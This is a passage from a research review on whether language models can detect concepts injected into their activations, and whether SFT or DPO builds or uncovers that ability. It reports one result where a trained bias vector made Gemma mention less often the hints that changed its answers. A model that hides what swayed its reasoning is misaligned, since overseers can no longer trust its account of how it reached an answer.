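ignoring clipping and differences in length. SFT compares the chosen answer with the model's current mixture. DPO compares it with the rejected answer, and GRPO compares the model's own answers with one another.

If a careful and a careless character have equal weights and are equally likely to write the chosen answer, SFT on that answer does not change those weights. If the careless character is three times as likely to write the rejected answer, $r_k(y_l)$ is 0.25 for the careful character and 0.75 for the careless one, so DPO raises the careful character's score and lowers the careless one's. The rejected answer distinguishes the two characters, but it has an effect only because the objective uses it, so the data and the objective cannot be rival explanations in this case.

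Persona selection could explain why Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy increased more under DPO than under SFT on the same chosen answers. The rejected answers may have made the agreeable character easier to pick out. Persona selection could also explain why DPO reduces false reports of injected thoughts, since a careful assistant would not make such reports.

Persona selection does not explain why, after DPO, a model says yes more often when a vector has been injected than when none has. A character's traits contain no information about whether a researcher has just added a vector at layer 25, so for the report to be accurate, the network must detect the change and the Assistant's answer must depend on it. Persona selection also does not explain why training on Macar and colleagues' pairs about feelings made the models' reports more accurate only with DPO, since SFT and DPO should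 both have favoured a character with something like an inner life. It could still be right if the network could already detect injections and the choice of character only determined whether the Assistant reported them.

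## The view that the tests do not show self-representation

The contrastive view depends on models' reports of injected thoughts, and sceptics doubt that these reports show self-monitoring. An injection might just disturb the model's answer, or the model might detect something odd without identifying it as part of its own state. This matters for the choice of objective because DPO's clearest effect on OLMo was to remove false positives, which could happen without any improvement in self-monitoring.

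### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the correct answer must depend on the model's internal states in a way that an observer could not work out from the text. Mutual information, $I(a;b)$, measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. For the text $t$, the activations $h(t)$ it produces and the correct answer $y$, they require $I(t;y)$ to be low and $I(h(t);y)$ to be high.

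No undisturbed model can meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because the text and the model's fixed parameters completely determine the activations, so anyone with a copy of the model could compute them. The requirement makes sense only for an observer with limited resources. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, builds that limit into its definition: a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper tested whether models could reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. Any reader can guess that erratic text came from a high temperature, so a model needs no special access to make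 the same guess.

Singh and colleagues' other condition is second-order computation. The model must represent its own processing and use that representation as input to a separate process. Privileged access does not guarantee this, because a language model computes everything from its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive computes that answer from its activations, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of processing in people by finding cases where one differs and the other does not. For example, two people can be equally accurate on a task but differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy.

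Concept injection gives privileged access by design, since the text is the same with or without an injection. It does not establish second-order computation, and Singh and colleagues argue that no purely behavioural test could. Requiring second-order computation is a demanding standard, and self-monitoring in the weaker sense of tracking the model's current state needs no separate mechanism. But even in this weaker sense, a yes answer is evidence of self-monitoring only if it comes from tracking the state, not from a disturbance that makes yes more likely.

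### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues had models predict labels derived from their own activations. The models read short first-person accounts of everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe to separate the wrong actions from the harmless ones, and sorted the accounts into two groups by how far their activations lay along the probe's direction. They showed a model some accounts with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

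However, these groups are closely related to the distinction between right and wrong, so a model could succeed just by judging the actions. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong labels before training the probe. The new probe still defined a real direction in the activations, but that direction had no ordinary meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the directions along which activations vary most. A probe given only the embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has processed them) predicted these labels about as well as the models did.

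A test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a similar weakness. Models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact (the capital of France is Paris) and a contrary claim in the prompt (it is Rome). For Gemma 3 27B, a probe given only the embeddings for "France" and "Rome" predicted the two strengths with 57% and 50% accuracy, while the model's own accuracy was 48% and 42%.

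These controls show that success on the original tests does not require access to internal states. The failure on shuffled labels is less informative, because a direction fitted to random labels may explain so little of the variation in the activations that even a model with access to its internal states would miss it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting the Disturbance* that success in Ji-An and colleagues' experiments depended on how interpretable the direction was and how much variation it explained.

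### Manipulated prompts and manipulated activations

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their prompt. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead used the prompt to tell the model, for instance, that it was obsessed with a concept or must mention it in every reply. They ran the test on instruct versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

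When the only options were an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B behaved much like Lindsey's Claude models, detecting some injected thoughts and giving few false positives. But Llama also classified manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a third option, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5 72B, which had almost never reported an injected thought in the two-option test, also could not distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated prompts.

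This is good evidence that these models do not specifically recognise an injection as a change to their own activations, but weaker evidence that they detect nothing internal. In the two-option test, a model that noticed the manipulated prompt had no correct way to report it. In the three-option test, the manipulation was plainly visible, so models that failed to name it may have been partly confused about the task, and the results did change with the wording. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts probably produce activations much like those an injection produces, in which case no model could always tell the two apart. They injected at layer 8 in Gemma's two-option test, whereas Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37, so the two results may concern different mechanisms.

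### Disturbances that weaken a "no"

An injection might also change the model's answer to any yes-or-no question, even one that isn't about its own state. To measure this, researchers compare logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let $m$ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If these are the only possible answers, the model answers yes with probability $\sigma(m)$. The two answers are equally likely when $m=0$, and the model almost always answers no when $m$ is large and negative.

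Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, $m$ averaged −3.96. Their strongest injection at the first layer raised the average by 3.19 to −0.77, so the model still leaned towards no. The same injection raised $m$ by 3.22 on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999, so a general shift towards yes explains the result in this model without any self-monitoring.

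Other models vary much more. *Introspection or entropy?* scores each of its 14 models by subtracting the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The mean score was +0.013 logits, but Qwen 1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama 3B +3.27, while OLMo 7B scored −2.79 and Qwen 32B −2.83. The post gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of −0.14 to +0.16, which is too narrow to describe the variation between models, because an interval across models with scores this far apart would extend at least one logit in each direction. The mean is therefore little help in predicting a particular model's score.

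Much of this variation depends on how confident the model initially was. Answers that began as a firm no moved furthest towards yes. The post then tested inverted questions, such as whether the Earth is round, and in several models, including Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B, the firm yes moved towards no. Injections therefore seem to weaken whichever answer the model favours. The pattern was less clear when the inverted question was about the injection itself. Injecting a vector made Qwen 14B more inclined to say that there had been no injection.

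### How a default "no" could produce DPO's result

This effect could explain the result for OLMo without any self-monitoring. Suppose an injection shrinks $m$ to a third of its value on every question and garbles 20% of replies, which count as no detection. Suppose also that the SFT model favors neither answer when asked about injected thoughts ($m=0$), and that DPO trains it to strongly favor "no" ($m=-6$).

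| | SFT model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ without an injection | 0 | −6 |
| Yes on control trials | 50% | 0.2% |
| $m$ with an injection | 0 | −2 |
| Yes on coherent injection trials | 50% | 11.9% |
| Yes on all injection trials | 40% | 9.5% |
| Detection minus false positives | −10 points | +9.3 points |

Macar and colleagues measured −11.5 and +9.8 points for the official SFT and DPO checkpoints. The example's numbers are invented, so their closeness to these measurements means little. But injections affect both models in the example in exactly the same way, so a stronger tendency to answer "no" is enough to change the score from negative to positive.

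The example also shows how a control could miss the effect. If $m=-12$ for the question of whether the Earth is flat, the same injection raises $m$ to −4, and the chance of a yes is still only 1.8%. Lindsey's control with Claude Opus 4.1 counted yes answers to unrelated questions, so it can't rule out a similar shift toward yes.

However, weakening a no can't raise the yes rate above 50%, because shrinking a negative $m$ toward zero never makes it positive. This limit is consistent with the result for OLMo, whose DPO checkpoint reported about one injection in ten. But the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, so something else must make $m$ positive for those concepts.

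Experiments on the largest open models also suggest that injections do more than make a model less likely to say no in general. Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors into Qwen3 235B and asked it absurd questions in a format similar to the detection question. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, it said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. At layer 30 and some others, though, it reported injections into itself more often than it answered yes to any control question. Lederman and Mahowald also measured the odds of yes at the middle layers on trials where the model eventually said no. Injections often raised these odds by a factor of 10 to 1,000 on the detection question but lowered them on simple factual questions,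 whereas a general shift away from no would have raised them on both.

If the objection is right about OLMo, SFT should work as well as DPO once its examples teach the model to say no reliably when there is nothing to detect. Macar and colleagues' SFT runs do not test this, because none of those models had learned to say no reliably. Their scores (detection rate minus false positive rate) were −13.5 or lower, so their false positive rates must have been at least 13.5%.

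### Swapped and reversed vectors

Gemma's high detection rates might come from a single direction in the activations that favours yes. An injection would then succeed whenever the concept's vector happened to point that way. Macar and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gave a direction $d$, which they scaled to length 1. Each concept vector is then the sum of a part along this direction and a remainder:

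$$v_c=(v_c\cdot d)\,d+r_c.$$

They replaced one part of each vector with the corresponding part of a random vector from the other group and measured detection again.

| Concepts | Detection with original vector | After swapping the part along $d$ | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Less often detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along $d$ moved the detection rate a little under half of the way towards the other group's, and so did swapping the remainder. If detection depended only on $d$, the first swap would have exchanged the two groups' rates and the second would have had no effect. The direction $d$ seems to have more to do with knowledge than with agreement. When Macar and colleagues converted it into token probabilities, one end favoured words such as "facts" and the other favoured words such as "confused".

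In another experiment, they injected the difference between two concept vectors, $v_A-v_B$, and then its opposite, $v_B-v_A$. If a vector works by pushing the answer along a single yes direction, its opposite must push towards no, so at most one of the two can trigger detection. Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that were detected more often, and in 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that were detected less often.

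These results rule out a single direction that produces a yes in proportion to the injection, but not a general weakening of a default no, because a disturbance in any direction could weaken that default. If the vectors in the two groups were of similar length, the gap between 23.3% and 3.2% suggests that something besides the size of the disturbance matters. Macar and colleagues' circuit analysis found features that promote a no until an injection suppresses them. This also fits a weakened default, but one that depends on specific internal features.

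They also tested whether the model might say yes only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept. In one version of the prompt, they invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. In another, they penalised any mention of a concept. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B still detected some injections and gave no false positives. Both models detected fewer injections and gave more false positives when the prompt left out the explanation of injections and asked only whether they noticed anything unusual.

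### Detection without content

Even if models detect injections, they may not be able to identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald call such detection "content-agnostic". Their main evidence is that the models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen3 235B named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

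Their other experiments separated detection from naming. In one, they changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 points but detection by at most 11.4 points, and neither model reported a thought without an injection. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when they had injected at layer 50 or later. Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones, which came about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. It seems that the model first reports a disturbance and then produces the right word because the vector makes that word more probable.

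The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* also supports this view. The test asked each model whether it detected a thought about, for example, oceans, while the injected vector represented either oceans or a very different concept. None of the 14 models shifted significantly further towards yes when the concepts matched. *Introspection or entropy?* concludes that the models were not monitoring their own states. However, a model that detected a disturbance but not its content would give the same result as one that detected nothing.

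In a comment on the post, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object that the injection continued while the models were answering, which adds noise to the answer and directly raises the probability of the concept's name. In *Latent Introspection*, they injected the vector only into an earlier part of the context. The Qwen model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, and 1.05 bits when the prompt accurately explained introspection in AI. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as such, and the information measure alone can't settle whether the model recognised them.

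### Tests with no yes-or-no answer

Injecting a vector can make a model less likely to say no, and a question with no default answer avoids this problem. Hahami and colleagues tested such a question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model whose yes-or-no answers had shown only a general shift. They gave it ten sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which one it was. The model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected vectors into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when they injected after roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers.

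Hahami and colleagues explain this in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between positions in the text. They injected a disturbance into one of five sentences at layer 2. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, increased their attention most to that sentence. The accuracy of the model's intermediate predictions then rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for the signal to reach the answer. They conclude that the model uses the same general-purpose machinery it uses for ordinary text, so this is not evidence of a dedicated second-order mechanism.

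Rubin and colleagues found that the location of an injection leaves a trace even in an untrained network. In OLMo 3 32B with random weights, a probe trained to identify which of nine sentences contained the injection was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe reached 98.3%, although the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the model mostly answered correctly, so it had learned to report information that a probe could already read from its activations.

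Both studies got their best results from injections in the earliest layers. Changing a sentence's vectors there is close to changing the input, so the model might pick out the altered sentence in the same way it would pick out a garbled one. The tests show that the model can locate a disturbance, but not that it represents the disturbance as a change in its own state.

In Fornasiere and colleagues' experiments, OLMo's SFT checkpoint almost always located noise and dropout. These disturbances were random, so the model could not have located them by reading an injected concept. If locating a disturbance counts as self-monitoring, a model can self-monitor without contrastive training.

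### Which tests cover which training stages

Most of the sceptics' controls do not compare training stages, so they can't show what an objective changed.

| Test | Model | Stages compared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no report of an injected concept (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | OLMo 3.1 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Yes-or-no report of noise or dropout (Fornasiere and colleagues) | OLMo 3.1 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
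| Which sentence had noise or dropout (Fornasiere and colleagues) | OLMo 3.1 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Which sentence had an injection (Rubin and colleagues) | OLMo 3 32B | Pretraining and base only |
| Unrelated factual questions (Hahami and colleagues; *Introspection or entropy?*) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; 14 open models | None |
| Manipulated prompts (Singh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 | None |
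| Swapped and reversed vectors (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | Gemma 3 27B | None |
| Wrong guesses and naming (Lederman and Mahowald) | Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B | None |

The case for DPO rests on yes-or-no reports, which are the most vulnerable to a change in the model's default answer. This objection still applies to OLMo, since a stronger tendency to answer no could explain both the loss of false positives and a detection rate of about one in ten. Fornasiere and colleagues' yes-or-no results for noise and dropout also support the objection. It is much weaker for Gemma, because of its high detection rates and the swap experiments. None of the models has been shown to perform second-order computation, though a model could monitor itself in the weaker sense without it.

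In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the year's main experiments on a wide range of models and described the results as "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

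The claim about objectives is easier to check because the OLMo checkpoints are public. Researchers could inject vectors into the SFT and DPO checkpoints and ask each one about injected thoughts, along with unrelated questions that it answers just as confidently without an injection. If DPO only teaches the model to answer no by default, injections should shift both kinds of answer equally. If DPO improves self-monitoring, injections should shift the answers about injected thoughts more than the unrelated answers, and this gap should be larger after DPO than after SFT.

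## Whether post-training builds the detection mechanism or uncovers it

OLMo's answers alone don't show whether DPO improved its self-monitoring or only changed its default answer, so researchers have looked at the computation behind the answers. To report an injection accurately, a model needs internal activity that differs between injection and control trials, and a path by which that activity changes the answer. Training could supply either one without the other. An objective that builds the mechanism shapes what the model represents about itself, whereas one that only lets an existing mechanism affect the answer shapes what the model says.

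### From an injected vector to a "yes"

Alongside attention, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B. They then replaced the output of each later component, one at a time, with its average output in control trials, which had no injection. Doing this to the layer-45 MLP lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest fall for any component. In the reverse experiment, they copied each component's output from an injection trial into a control trial, and only the layer-45 MLP clearly raised detection. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect.

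Macar and colleagues used transcoders to see what the MLPs compute. A transcoder approximates an MLP's output as a sparse sum of features. They ranked the features by how strongly they pushed the answer towards "no" and kept the top 200, which they call gates. In ordinary web text, the top-ranked gate is most active just before an emphatic "no". In the injection test, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add a concept's vector or subtract it.

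A feature that responded only to the injected vector could not behave this way. In simplified form, its activity would be $\max(0,\,b+\alpha s)$, where $\alpha$ is the injection strength, $s$ measures how well the vector matches the feature, and $b$ is the activity without an injection. As $\alpha$ increases, this expression can rise or fall, but it can't do both. Now suppose that one earlier feature responds when $\alpha$ is positive, another responds when it is negative, and both suppress the gate. The gate's activity is then

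$$g(\alpha)=\max\big(0,\;g_0-c\max(0,\alpha)-c\max(0,-\alpha)\big)=\max\big(0,\;g_0-c|\alpha|\big),$$

which is highest at $\alpha=0$ and falls on both sides.

Macar and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers that could play this role, which they call evidence carriers. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others, such as features for interjections, respond to many concepts. Evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. On this account, an injection activates many evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and so allow the answer to change from "no" to "yes".

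### Interventions on the circuit

To test the gates, Macar and colleagues left the injected vector in place and set the gates to their activity on control trials, where nothing is injected. This turned the gates back on, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this "ablating" the gates, although it restores the gates' default activity. They also gave the gates in control trials the activity they have during an injection, and the model then claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore control much of the report, though not all of it.

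Two further results help to distinguish the gates' role from other explanations. The 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no measurable effect on detection, so the injection does not seem to work by exciting features that favour agreement. Restoring the gates also did much less damage to the model's ability to name the concept than to detection. When the researchers started the reply with a claim of detection, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time before they restored the gates and 46.2% afterwards.

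The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Resetting 441,000 of them, about 7% of the features in the dictionaries for these layers, lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. But this removes a large part of the network's response to the injection, which would probably reduce detection whatever the mechanism. Resetting the carriers that feed the top gate roughly doubled its activity, but the researchers had chosen those features because they suppress the gate. Across concepts, the correlation between this gate's activity and the detection rate was only −0.23, so a single gate explains little about why the model detects some concepts, such as garlic, but misses others, such as silk.

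A simpler process might also contribute to the gate's response. Gemma rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each MLP, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the stream, including whatever keeps the gate active. This is probably not the main cause, because it should make longer concept vectors easier to detect, and they were slightly harder to detect (the correlation between length and detection rate was −0.15).

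Zou and colleagues found a similar division of labour using a different method. Their test asks the model which of ten positions contains an injection. They searched for sets of 32 attention heads (3 to 4% of the total) whose outputs control whether the model reports any position. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from control trials made the models answer "none" more often, even on injection trials. One or two heads in a later layer mostly determined which position the model named. When the researchers gave the 32 heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the later heads their outputs from an injection at another, the models named the later heads' position on 38 to 40% of trials and the 32 heads' position on 3 to 5%.

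This seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that no attention head matters much, but the tasks differ. Zou and colleagues injected at a single earlier position, so attention had to carry the signal to the answer. In Macar and colleagues' test, the vector was still present while the model was answering. Zou and colleagues also object that a transcoder only approximates the model and may contain features the model does not use. Their own method avoids this problem by searching directly for heads that change the report. That search was likely to find some, but random sets of the same size had smaller effects. They tested only instruct models, so their results don't show when the gating develops.

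### The base model

The case that post-training builds the mechanism comes from comparing three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the base model, the instruct model, and the instruct model after Macar and colleagues removed a direction that drives refusals. The rates are for an injection strength of 2.

| | Base | Instruct | Instruct without refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | About 40% | 10.8% | 63.8% |
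| False positive rate | 42.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Does the layer-45 MLP stand out? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the top gate peak when there is no injection? | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly |

Macar and colleagues conclude that the circuit is absent from the base model and that post-training develops it. Their data on individual gates are a little less clear-cut, because the characteristic peak was absent from the base model for one gate in layer 50 but still present, though much weaker, for two gates in layer 45.

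The gate comparison has two limitations. It used transcoders trained on the instruct model for all three versions. This made it possible to follow the same features across versions, but the base model might do a similar computation with features that the instruct model's transcoders don't capture. The gates also promote "no", and the base model has no strong tendency to say no in this test. A gate that starts with little activity can't drop much when a vector is injected. The weak response of the base model's gates could therefore mean that post-training built the default "no" rather than the sensitivity to injections.

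The layer-by-layer test has a related problem, even though it doesn't depend on a dictionary. The base model answers yes about equally often with and without an injection, so there was no detection to remove. We would expect the test to find no crucial component in such a model, whether or not its activations contain a signal. It would be more informative to check whether the evidence carriers respond to injections in the base model as they do in the instruct model.

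### Removing the refusal direction

If post-training teaches a model to deny having thoughts, the instruct model may detect more injections than it reports. The comparison in the table supports this. Removing the refusal direction raised detection by 53 percentage points and false positives by only 7.3. The model both detected and named the concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Removing a random direction of the same size did not help. The gates responded as usual, so the refusal direction seems to be a separate obstacle.

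This result shows that post-training can hide an ability, but not that the ability came from pretraining, because the model had already been post-trained when the researchers removed the direction. The base model's answers are evidence against the idea that post-training only hides detection. The base model has had no refusal training, so it should show any ability that refusal training merely covers up, but its answers don't distinguish trials with something to detect from control trials. Post-training must therefore contribute something, even if only a reliable "no" on control trials.

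Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other instruct models with a simpler method of removing the direction. Discrimination rose in all four at the best setting. It rose least in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the largest gain was 14.6 points and the average gain at strength 2 was negligible. Refusal training therefore seems to hide considerable ability in Gemma but much less in OLMo, the model from which the evidence about training stages comes.

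### A trained bias vector

Macar and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma's reports with as little training as possible. They froze the instruct model and trained one bias vector, with only 5,376 components, which they added to an MLP's output whether or not a concept was injected. The 8,000 training examples covered 400 concepts. Half had an injection, and the target answers either named the injected concept or denied detecting one. On 100 new concepts, the best vector, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7 points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

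A constant vector carries no information about whether a particular trial includes an injection, so that information must come from the rest of the network. Let $m$ again be the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". Suppose $m=-12$ on control trials and $m=-3$ on injection trials, so the model answers yes to about 5% of injections. If the bias vector adds 5 to $m$ on every trial, the values become −7 and +2, and the model answers yes to 88% of injections and 0.1% of controls. The vector shifts both kinds of trial equally, but it makes an existing difference between them visible in the answers.

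The real vector may do more than this, because it passes through many later layers and can change what they compute. With the vector added, the top gate was less active and features in the last few layers contributed more to the answer. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The example above also works if an injection only weakens a default "no", so the large gain doesn't refute the sceptics' objection.

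Whatever ability the vector uncovers is narrow. Macar and colleagues tested whether it also helped Gemma recognise text that someone else had placed in its replies. Its detection rate fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Gemma also became less open about its reasoning. When a hint in the question changed its answer, the rate at which it mentioned the hint fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. With the vector, its answers in these tests were about half as long. The researchers think the vector mainly makes Gemma more assertive, which helps it overcome a habit of denial but hurts when it needs to question its own output.

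They trained the vector only on the instruct model. A vector trained the same way on the base model would test the two explanations more directly. If it also produced accurate reports, pretraining must have supplied most of what detection requires.

### Signals in a model that denies injections

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues brought out a model's hidden ability to detect injected concepts by changing only the prompt. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of their main model, the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while it read the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through what it had stored about the earlier text.

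By default the model answered "no" on trials with and without an injection, but the logit lens showed a difference between them inside the network. The difference appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The document that raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

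Length and a positive tone don't explain the improvement. Accuracy (the average of the rates of correct answers on injection and control trials) was 70% with the explanation, but at most 57% when the same question came with meaningless filler, a cheerful text about gardening or a text about human introspection. The model didn't seem to need a correct description of the intervention, since it did about as well when told, wrongly, that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. It did better still, with 68 to 84% accuracy, when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". That question is easier, because an injected concept could make the model say yes even if it hadn't detected that anyone had changed its state.

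The same document had different effects on other models. It raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6% in Qwen2.5 72B, but several unrelated documents worked about as well. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model began to report injections on 97% of control trials. A prompt that reveals detection in one model can therefore produce false reports in another.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons why the signal fades in the last layers. Training on human feedback may penalise claims to unusual abilities, pretraining text may contain few examples of AI systems that introspect, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no". They tested none of these, and only the first would make post-training responsible for hiding the signal. They studied only post-trained models, so they can't tell whether the signal itself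 comes from pretraining.

Ferrara found a smaller gap of the same kind in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but it expressed less confidence when Ferrara had altered its computation. When an altered trial was compared with an unaltered one, confidence was lower on the altered trial 64.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some information about the change therefore reached the model's output without affecting its answer.

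### Training models to affirm internal states

DPO on Macar and colleagues' preference pairs about feelings is another way to weaken denial. The pairs covered topics such as emotions and subjective experience, so they could not teach the models what an injection is like. If this training improves detection, it probably does so by removing an obstacle.

Discrimination improved in all five instruct models after training on preference pairs whose chosen answer claimed only that something in the model plays a role similar to a human feeling. Pairs whose chosen answer claimed internal states outright helped every model except Ministral 8B at the same injection strength. Both sets gave more consistent gains than ordinary preference pairs from Ai2's dataset, so extra preference training alone does not explain the result. False positives stayed near zero.

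Macar and colleagues mention only in a footnote that SFT failed on the same data, and they give no numbers, so the size of the difference from DPO is unknown. The failure complicates the idea that denial is the only obstacle. Both objectives taught the models to affirm internal states, but accurate reporting also requires answering "no" when nothing has happened. The models continued to do this under DPO but often stopped under SFT. The choice of objective can therefore matter even when training only uncovers an ability.

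### How far both answers can be true

Both explanations could be right, each about a different part of the mechanism. Pretraining could supply a signal that something has disturbed the activations, and post-training could build the connection from that signal to an accurate report. Refusal training could then weaken that connection.

There is good evidence for the first part. OLMo's base model can already pick out an altered sentence, and Fornasiere and colleagues found that this ability develops during pretraining. The traces that Rubin and colleagues found in untrained networks also last. At the strongest setting, a probe reading the activations 256 tokens after the end of the list was right 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% when there was no injection. Because untrained networks also have such traces, finding them in a base model is weak evidence that it monitors itself unless the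 model is also shown to use them.

The evidence for the second part is less complete. Gemma's gates show how a disturbance can override a default "no", and they respond much more strongly after post-training. Post-training might have created the connection between the disturbance and the gates, which would be a change in self-monitoring. Or it might have made the gates more active by default when the connection already existed, which would mainly be a change in how the model answers. The comparison of base and instruct models fits either possibility.

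It is also unclear which objective is responsible. Macar and colleagues traced the circuit in Gemma because suitable transcoders were publicly available, but they could compare the model only before and after Google's post-training. The evidence that detection appears with DPO comes from OLMo, where they did not trace a circuit. Their short DPO run on Gemma's base model produced too little detection to connect the OLMo result to the Gemma circuit. DPO may build gates in OLMo like those in Gemma, but nobody has shown this.

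One test that would not require new transcoders is to train a separate bias vector on each OLMo checkpoint, with the same data and number of steps. If the vector made the SFT checkpoint's reports as accurate as the DPO checkpoint's, the SFT model must already have had a usable signal, and DPO mainly changed how the model answers. If the vector worked only after DPO, that would be much better evidence that preference training builds part of the mechanism.

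## Why a contrastive signal might produce a self-model, and what the ablations say

Nobody has established why preference training helps OLMo 3.1 32B detect injected concepts, a question that Macar and colleagues left open. The mathematics of the losses suggests four possible explanations, and the OLMo training runs allow a partial check of each. A strong rival explanation is that the choice of loss matters much less than whether the training answers depend on the model's internal state.

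### The gradients

Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. For SFT on one example, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This formula mentions only the example answer, but the step also depends on what the model currently predicts. At a single position, it changes the logit of each token $v$ in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[v=y_t]-p_v,$$

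where $p_v$ is the token's current probability and $\mathbf{1}[v=y_t]$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example continues with B. SFT changes their logits in proportion to −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, so the token that falls most is the one the model favoured.

For DPO, write $\Delta$ again for the chosen answer's gain over the rejected one since training began. The gradient is

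$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

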